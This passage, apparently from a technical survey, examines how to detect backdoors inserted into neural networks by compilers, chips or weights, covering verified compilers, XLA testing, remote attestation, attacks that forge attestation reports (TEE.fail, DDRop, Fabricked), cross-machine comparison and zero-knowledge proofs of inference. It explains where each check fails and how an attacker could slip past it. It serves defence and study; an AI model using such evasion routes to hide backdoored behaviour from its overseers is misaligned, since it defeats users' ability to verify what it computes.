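That suits one of the situations that worried Clifford and colleagues, in which a stranger offers to add support for a new chip to an open-source compiler. The maintainers could check the stranger's mappings without trusting the stranger. So far, Gaonkar and colleagues have verified mappings for only two open-source accelerators. The hardest proof involved 29 loops, nested up to seven deep. A person has to match the loops in the two programs and describe how the data is arranged in memory. The solver then checks the proof for fixed data sizes.

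Bolt also depends on a correct model of the hardware. *TensorLift* (2026) extracts such a model from the circuit description, with computer-checked proofs for the core calculations and data movements. It tests the remaining operations without proving them correct, including the pooling and convolution that the digit classifier uses.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares two whole implementations of a language model, one in a standard research library and one in vLLM. It proves some of its matching rules and accepts others after random tests, so a wrong rule could make it declare two different programs equivalent. It also depends on TorchDynamo, the part of PyTorch's compiler that turns a model into a graph. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) explains that two other parts then translate that graph into low-level code and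 machine code. The comparison would not cover a backdoor added at either stage.

| Stage of compilation | What researchers have proved | What the proofs leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the model as a graph | Nothing in the work described here | The whole stage |
| Rewriting the graph | Individual rules (*TensorRight*, *Axon*) | Rounding, and any code that changes the graph without using the rules |
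| Choosing accelerator instructions | Selected mappings (Gaonkar and colleagues) and generated backends | Most existing compilers and chips |
| Producing machine code | Verified compilers for ordinary languages | The code generators in widely used neural network compilers |
| Describing the hardware | Core operations (*TensorLift*) | Other operations, and the manufactured chip |

The second row matters most for ImpNet, whose code adds a detector directly to the graph instead of misusing a rewrite rule. A compiler could therefore have a proof for every rewrite rule and still insert the backdoor. To exclude that, someone would have to verify the whole compiler or validate the output of each compilation.

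Companies that run compilers at scale rely on testing. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tests the version of XLA for its own accelerators. Google has nearly 200,000 test cases, but they still miss some errors that silently change a model's results. Part of the difficulty is that the graphs XLA compiles can be very large. In a sample of about 200,000 graphs from Google's production systems, more than 40% had over 10,000 operations.

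Google therefore also generates random test programs and compares different ways of compiling operations taken from real models. This work has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs. The comparisons are poor at finding backdoors, because they allow for small numerical differences and their inputs would not contain an attacker's trigger. The system's AI agents might do better. They read the compiler's source code to decide what to test, and an agent that reads every line could find a pattern detector that doesn't belong there. Cano and colleagues used the agents to look for mistakes, and nobody appears to have tested them on a deliberately hidden backdoor.

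Gaonkar and colleagues mention one project that verifies a neural network compiler down to the hardware. It applies translation validation to a series of small steps, using information the compiler supplies about each. The compiler was written for this purpose and works only with a restricted family of reconfigurable chips, so it doesn't help anyone who needs to run a model on an ordinary GPU.

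## Checking the machine that runs the model

Rebuilding a compiled file can show that it came from particular weights and a trustworthy compiler. Someone who uses the model through a cloud service still doesn't know whether the company's server loaded that file, or whether the chip ran it correctly. As evidence, the server's hardware can sign a report about the software it started, another machine can repeat the computation, or the server can supply a mathematical proof with its answer.

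### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a chip signs a report that identifies the software it has started, and a distant user checks the report before trusting the machine. It is part of confidential computing, in which a processor runs a customer's program in a protected area that the server's owner should be unable to read or alter. The area usually holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can join the protected area from the H100 generation onward.

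Suppose a company rents a server to run the digit classifier. The procedure goes like this:

1. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, trusted firmware on the server computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the launch measurement.
2. **Signing.** The processor signs a report containing the measurement, and the GPU signs another about its own firmware and settings. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain that Nvidia burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture. Only one small security processor on the GPU can read it, and the key that signs reports derives from the chip's built-in identity.
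3. **Verification.** The company's software checks that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers, then compares the measurements with the values it expects.
4. **Release.** If everything matches, the company sends the virtual machine its secrets, such as the key that decrypts the weights.

Confidential computing slows a model only slightly. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* measured a language model with 397 billion weights and found a 1.0% to 7.5% drop in throughput, mostly from encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPU. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual answers, but it also won't detect a bit that flips a week later.

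The launch measurement covers only what the virtual machine contains when it starts. If the machine downloads the classifier's weights and compiled library afterwards, a program inside it has to hash those files and add the results to the evidence. Spoczynski and Melara's proposed GPU hashing method could do this for large models, but they list its link to hardware attestation as a future capability that depends on new Intel features.

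When attestation covers the weights and library, it can expose a cloud company that swaps the approved library for one with an added pattern detector, because the hash changes. But if the approved library already contained the detector, the hash matches, and attestation can only link the running program to its signed build records.

Attestation also cannot expose a trojan that the manufacturer put in the chip's circuits, because it measures only software and settings. A chip containing the hidden memory that Warnecke and colleagues designed would still hold a genuine key and sign a genuine report. The manufacturer supplies the expected values for the GPU's firmware, and may also run the service that checks them. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of generative models, explicitly assumes that Intel's processor and Nvidia's H100 are trustworthy and leaves physical attacks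 out of scope.

Outsiders have few ways to test that assumption. Gu and colleagues found that most of Nvidia's confidential computing software is closed, either embedded in the GPU or distributed only as binaries. They had to work out its design from patents, the public parts of the driver and messages they intercepted between components.

### Forged reports

Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 show that a server's owner can sometimes forge a report without the manufacturer's help.

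In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) stole the signing key itself. Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same scrambled bytes. The researchers put a circuit board costing under $1,000 between the processor and a memory module and recorded those bytes. When Intel's software signs something, it repeatedly looks up entries in a small table, and which entries it looks up depends on the secret key. By recognising the scrambled entries, the researchers reconstructed the key from a single signing operation. They could then sign any report they liked, including one for a machine with no protection.

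They also ran GPU programs, including a language model interface, outside the protected area and passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Once the processor's report was forged, there was no reliable evidence that the GPU that signed its report belonged to the machine that did the work.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows how to change what the key signs without attacking the key itself. A board built from $159 of parts makes a memory module silently discard chosen writes. The old contents stay in place and still decrypt correctly, and the processor can't check whether they are up to date. On Intel TDX, this let the researchers overwrite the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement, even in TDX's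 stronger integrity mode. An operator could use this attack to run a library that contains ImpNet's detector and present a report for the clean library.

Both attacks need someone to open the server, but Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, needs only control of the boot firmware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, malicious firmware can skip the step that locks the processor's memory routing. The table that protects virtual machines then never gets set up, although the processor reports that it has been. This let the researchers forge AMD attestation reports every time they tried.

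| Attack | Access needed | Effect on attestation | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Server software, plus a board on the memory connection | Forged Intel reports, and a GPU report borrowed from another computer | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |
| Fabricked | Boot firmware | Forged AMD reports | AMD issued firmware updates |
| DDRop | Server software, plus one brief visit to install a board | Genuine Intel signature on a false measurement | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |

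Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations. Both companies gave the same reason for not addressing DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. A fix would be hard in any case, since Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. AMD has made an exception for another attack that requires physical access, which it decided to mitigate even though it considers the attack out of scope, as its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* explains.

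The manufacturers are applying limits they had already published, but those limits fit poorly with a technology meant to protect customers from their cloud provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that technicians, people who handle servers in transit and governments with legal powers can all get brief access. How far a report can be trusted therefore depends on who holds the machine. Forging one in a large company's guarded data centre would take an insider or an intruder, but a report from an anonymous operator provides little assurance. Chuang and colleagues say some services have responded by checking that the hardware is in a known data centre, or by accepting only listed processors.

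Hardware that detects tampering is also in development, but not yet for these servers. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a family of adaptive chips with a sensor layer bonded to the back. If someone removes the layer, the chip will not start. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027. The sensor protects the chip itself, whereas the boards used in TEE.fail and DDRop sit outside the chip, next to the memory.

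An attestation report can be accurate but describe a different machine from the one receiving the user's data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a flaw that can cause a user to verify a legitimate server but send data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected systems in use, including the one Meta built for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

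### Running the input on a second machine

A user who doesn't want to rely on the manufacturer can run the same input on independent hardware, or in software on an ordinary processor, and compare the answers. If *y* is the deployed machine's list of scores and *y′* the reference's, the checker accepts the answer when

the largest difference between *y* and *y′* ≤ τ,

where τ is a tolerance. It can't simply be zero, because honest GPUs disagree in the last digits. Möller and colleagues kept to GPUs from one manufacturer because switching manufacturers also changes the software underneath, which adds further deviations. The reference that is most independent of the deployed chip therefore tends to need the widest tolerance.

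In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word and every word after it. A checker can avoid this problem by giving the reference the text that the deployed model produced and comparing the scores at each word.

An attacker can also exploit the tolerance. In the earlier near-tie example, a checker with a tolerance of ten millionths would accept both sets of scores, although one gives the label "7" and the other "1". Comparing the labels as well would catch the change, but it would also flag every near-tie that nobody has tampered with. This makes hardware-triggered backdoors like those Möller and colleagues built hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between chips.

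Deterministic inference narrows the tolerance by fixing the order of additions. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the variation on a single kind of GPU to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its kernels add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. They sent one prompt 1,000 times to a language model with 235 billion weights, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the kernels to use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

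The fixed order slows the model. In the group's test on a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, reported an average slowdown of about 34% for their own version.

These methods make one kind of chip repeat its own results, but they don't make different kinds agree. The GPU's circuits fix part of the order, and a reference on another chip would have to imitate that part too. Exact agreement is therefore easiest between two identical chips, which is a poor arrangement for finding a trojan. If a manufacturer built HAMLOCK's circuits into every chip it sold, two of them would give the same wrong answer. (Two identical chips would still disagree if an attacker had loaded the hidden memory in only one of them.)

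Integer arithmetic avoids the conflict where it is available. A checker could set τ to zero for an 8-bit classifier like the one Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested, and still use different chips. But many quantized language models keep some steps in floating point, and those steps would need a fixed order as well.

### Which inputs to compare

Even an exact comparison of the two machines will miss a backdoor if they never receive its trigger, and random test images will almost never contain a trigger as rare as ImpNet's. Comparing the machines on random images does work against cruder trojans, such as the image counter in FINN-Tro.

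To catch a backdoor that needs a rare trigger, the checker has to rerun the inputs that the system receives in use, since those are the ones an attacker can control. If it reruns a randomly chosen share *q* of them and the attacker uses the trigger *t* times, the chance of catching at least one use is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

| Share of live inputs rerun | Attacker uses the trigger once | Attacker uses it 20 times |
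|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table assumes that the reference is free of the backdoor and that every triggered answer differs from the reference's answer by more than the tolerance. An attacker who needs only one success will usually get past a checker that reruns only a sample. Rerunning everything at least doubles the computation, and a software reference may be far slower than the accelerator. Instead of sampling at random, the operator can recheck the answers with the highest stakes, such as every large payment that a model approves.

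To prevent an attack, the comparison also has to finish before the system acts on the model's output. A bank can hold a payment for a few seconds while a second machine checks it, but a car approaching a stop sign may have to act first, in which case the comparison can reveal an attack only afterward. Warnecke and colleagues add that a mismatch between the two versions doesn't reveal the trigger or how the backdoor works. An investigator who has kept the exact input can still run it again and look for the trigger.

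The reference needs its own compiler as well as its own chip, since a malicious compiler would add the same backdoor to both copies.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets a user check an answer without repeating the whole computation or trusting the chip that did it. The publisher first releases a commitment to the weights, a short value that works like a hash in that nobody can later open it to a different set of weights. For each input *x*, the server returns an output *y* and a proof of this statement:

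There are weights *W* that match the published commitment, and F(*x*; *W*) = *y*.

F is the agreed sequence of operations. A sound proof system makes it infeasible to produce a valid proof of a false statement, except with negligible probability. Many systems are also zero-knowledge, so the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement, and a company can prove which model it used while keeping the model secret.

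A check on matrix multiplication that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s shows why verifying can take much less work than computing. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), and it returns C = (19 22; 43 50),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The checker picks a random vector, say *r* = (3, 5), and multiplies it by each side:

- B*r* = (45, 61), so A(B*r*) = (167, 379).
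- C*r* = (167, 379), which matches.

If a trojan had changed the 50 to 51, C*r* would be (167, 384) and the check would fail. If the arithmetic is exact modulo a prime *p*, and *r* is drawn at random after the chip has returned C, a wrong result passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

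This check requires the user to have both matrices. Proof systems for neural networks extend the idea of testing a long calculation at random points, so that the user needs only the commitment, the input, the output and the proof. Functions such as ReLU are awkward to express in the arithmetic these proofs use, so many systems handle them with tables of permitted input-output pairs.

Producing the proof is the expensive part. These are published times for language models:

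| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| *zkLLM* (2024) | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes for one inference |
| *zkGPT* (2025) | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | Under 25 seconds for one inference |
| *zkPyTorch* (2025) | Llama 3, eight billion weights | About 150 seconds per token |

The systems ran on different hardware and proved different amounts of text, so their times aren't directly comparable. At 150 seconds per token (a word or part of one), proving a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours, while an ordinary GPU can generate it in seconds. Proving is getting faster, though. *zkGPT* reports speeds at least 185 times those of two systems published the year before. Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one, and the proof in *zkLLM* is under 200 kilobytes.

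An operator could also limit proofs to disputed answers. If a car misread a stop sign and its maker had kept the image, investigators could ask for a proof that the committed weights produce "right of way" for that image. If a hardware trojan had caused the mistake, the maker could not supply that proof. This works only if the car and the proof system use the same arithmetic. Otherwise, when two labels score almost equally, the maker might also be unable to prove an answer that the hardware computed correctly.

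### What a proof leaves to trust

The chip that computes the answer doesn't need to be trustworthy, because a trojan or a flipped bit that changes the answer also makes the statement false. The user still has to run the check on some machine, but the check is small enough to repeat on computers from several manufacturers.

The operations in F need more care because a program has to translate the model's description into the form that the proof system uses, and a malicious program could add a pattern detector. The server would then correctly prove that the altered network gave the attacker's answer. The user, or someone the user trusts, therefore has to repeat the translation from the original description and confirm that it produces the same checking procedure.

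A proof also provides no evidence that the weights are harmless. The supplier of a *BadNets* classifier could commit to its weights, and the classifier's answers to images with a bright corner would all come with valid proofs. A backdoor like FloatDoor, which exploits differences between chips, would lose its trigger because the proof fixes a single exact result. But proof systems generally replace floating-point numbers with integers, which is a form of quantization. Someone who knew the conversion in advance might prepare weights that become harmful when converted, although there appears to be no published test of this.

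The table compares the three methods, assuming that attestation covers the weights and the compiled file, that the second machine reruns every live input, and that the server proves every answer.

| Method | Malicious compiler | Chip trojan | Bit flip in memory | Crafted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Misses the backdoor, but identifies the compiled file so that others can rebuild it | Misses it | Misses a flip after startup | Misses them |
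| Comparison with a second machine | Catches a wrong answer if the reference uses an honest compiler | Catches a wrong answer if the reference chip lacks the trojan | Catches a wrong answer outside the tolerance | Catches them only if the two machines give different answers |
| Cryptographic proof | Catches a wrong answer if F comes from the original description | Catches a wrong answer | Catches a wrong answer | Misses them, except those that rely on differences between chips or compilers |
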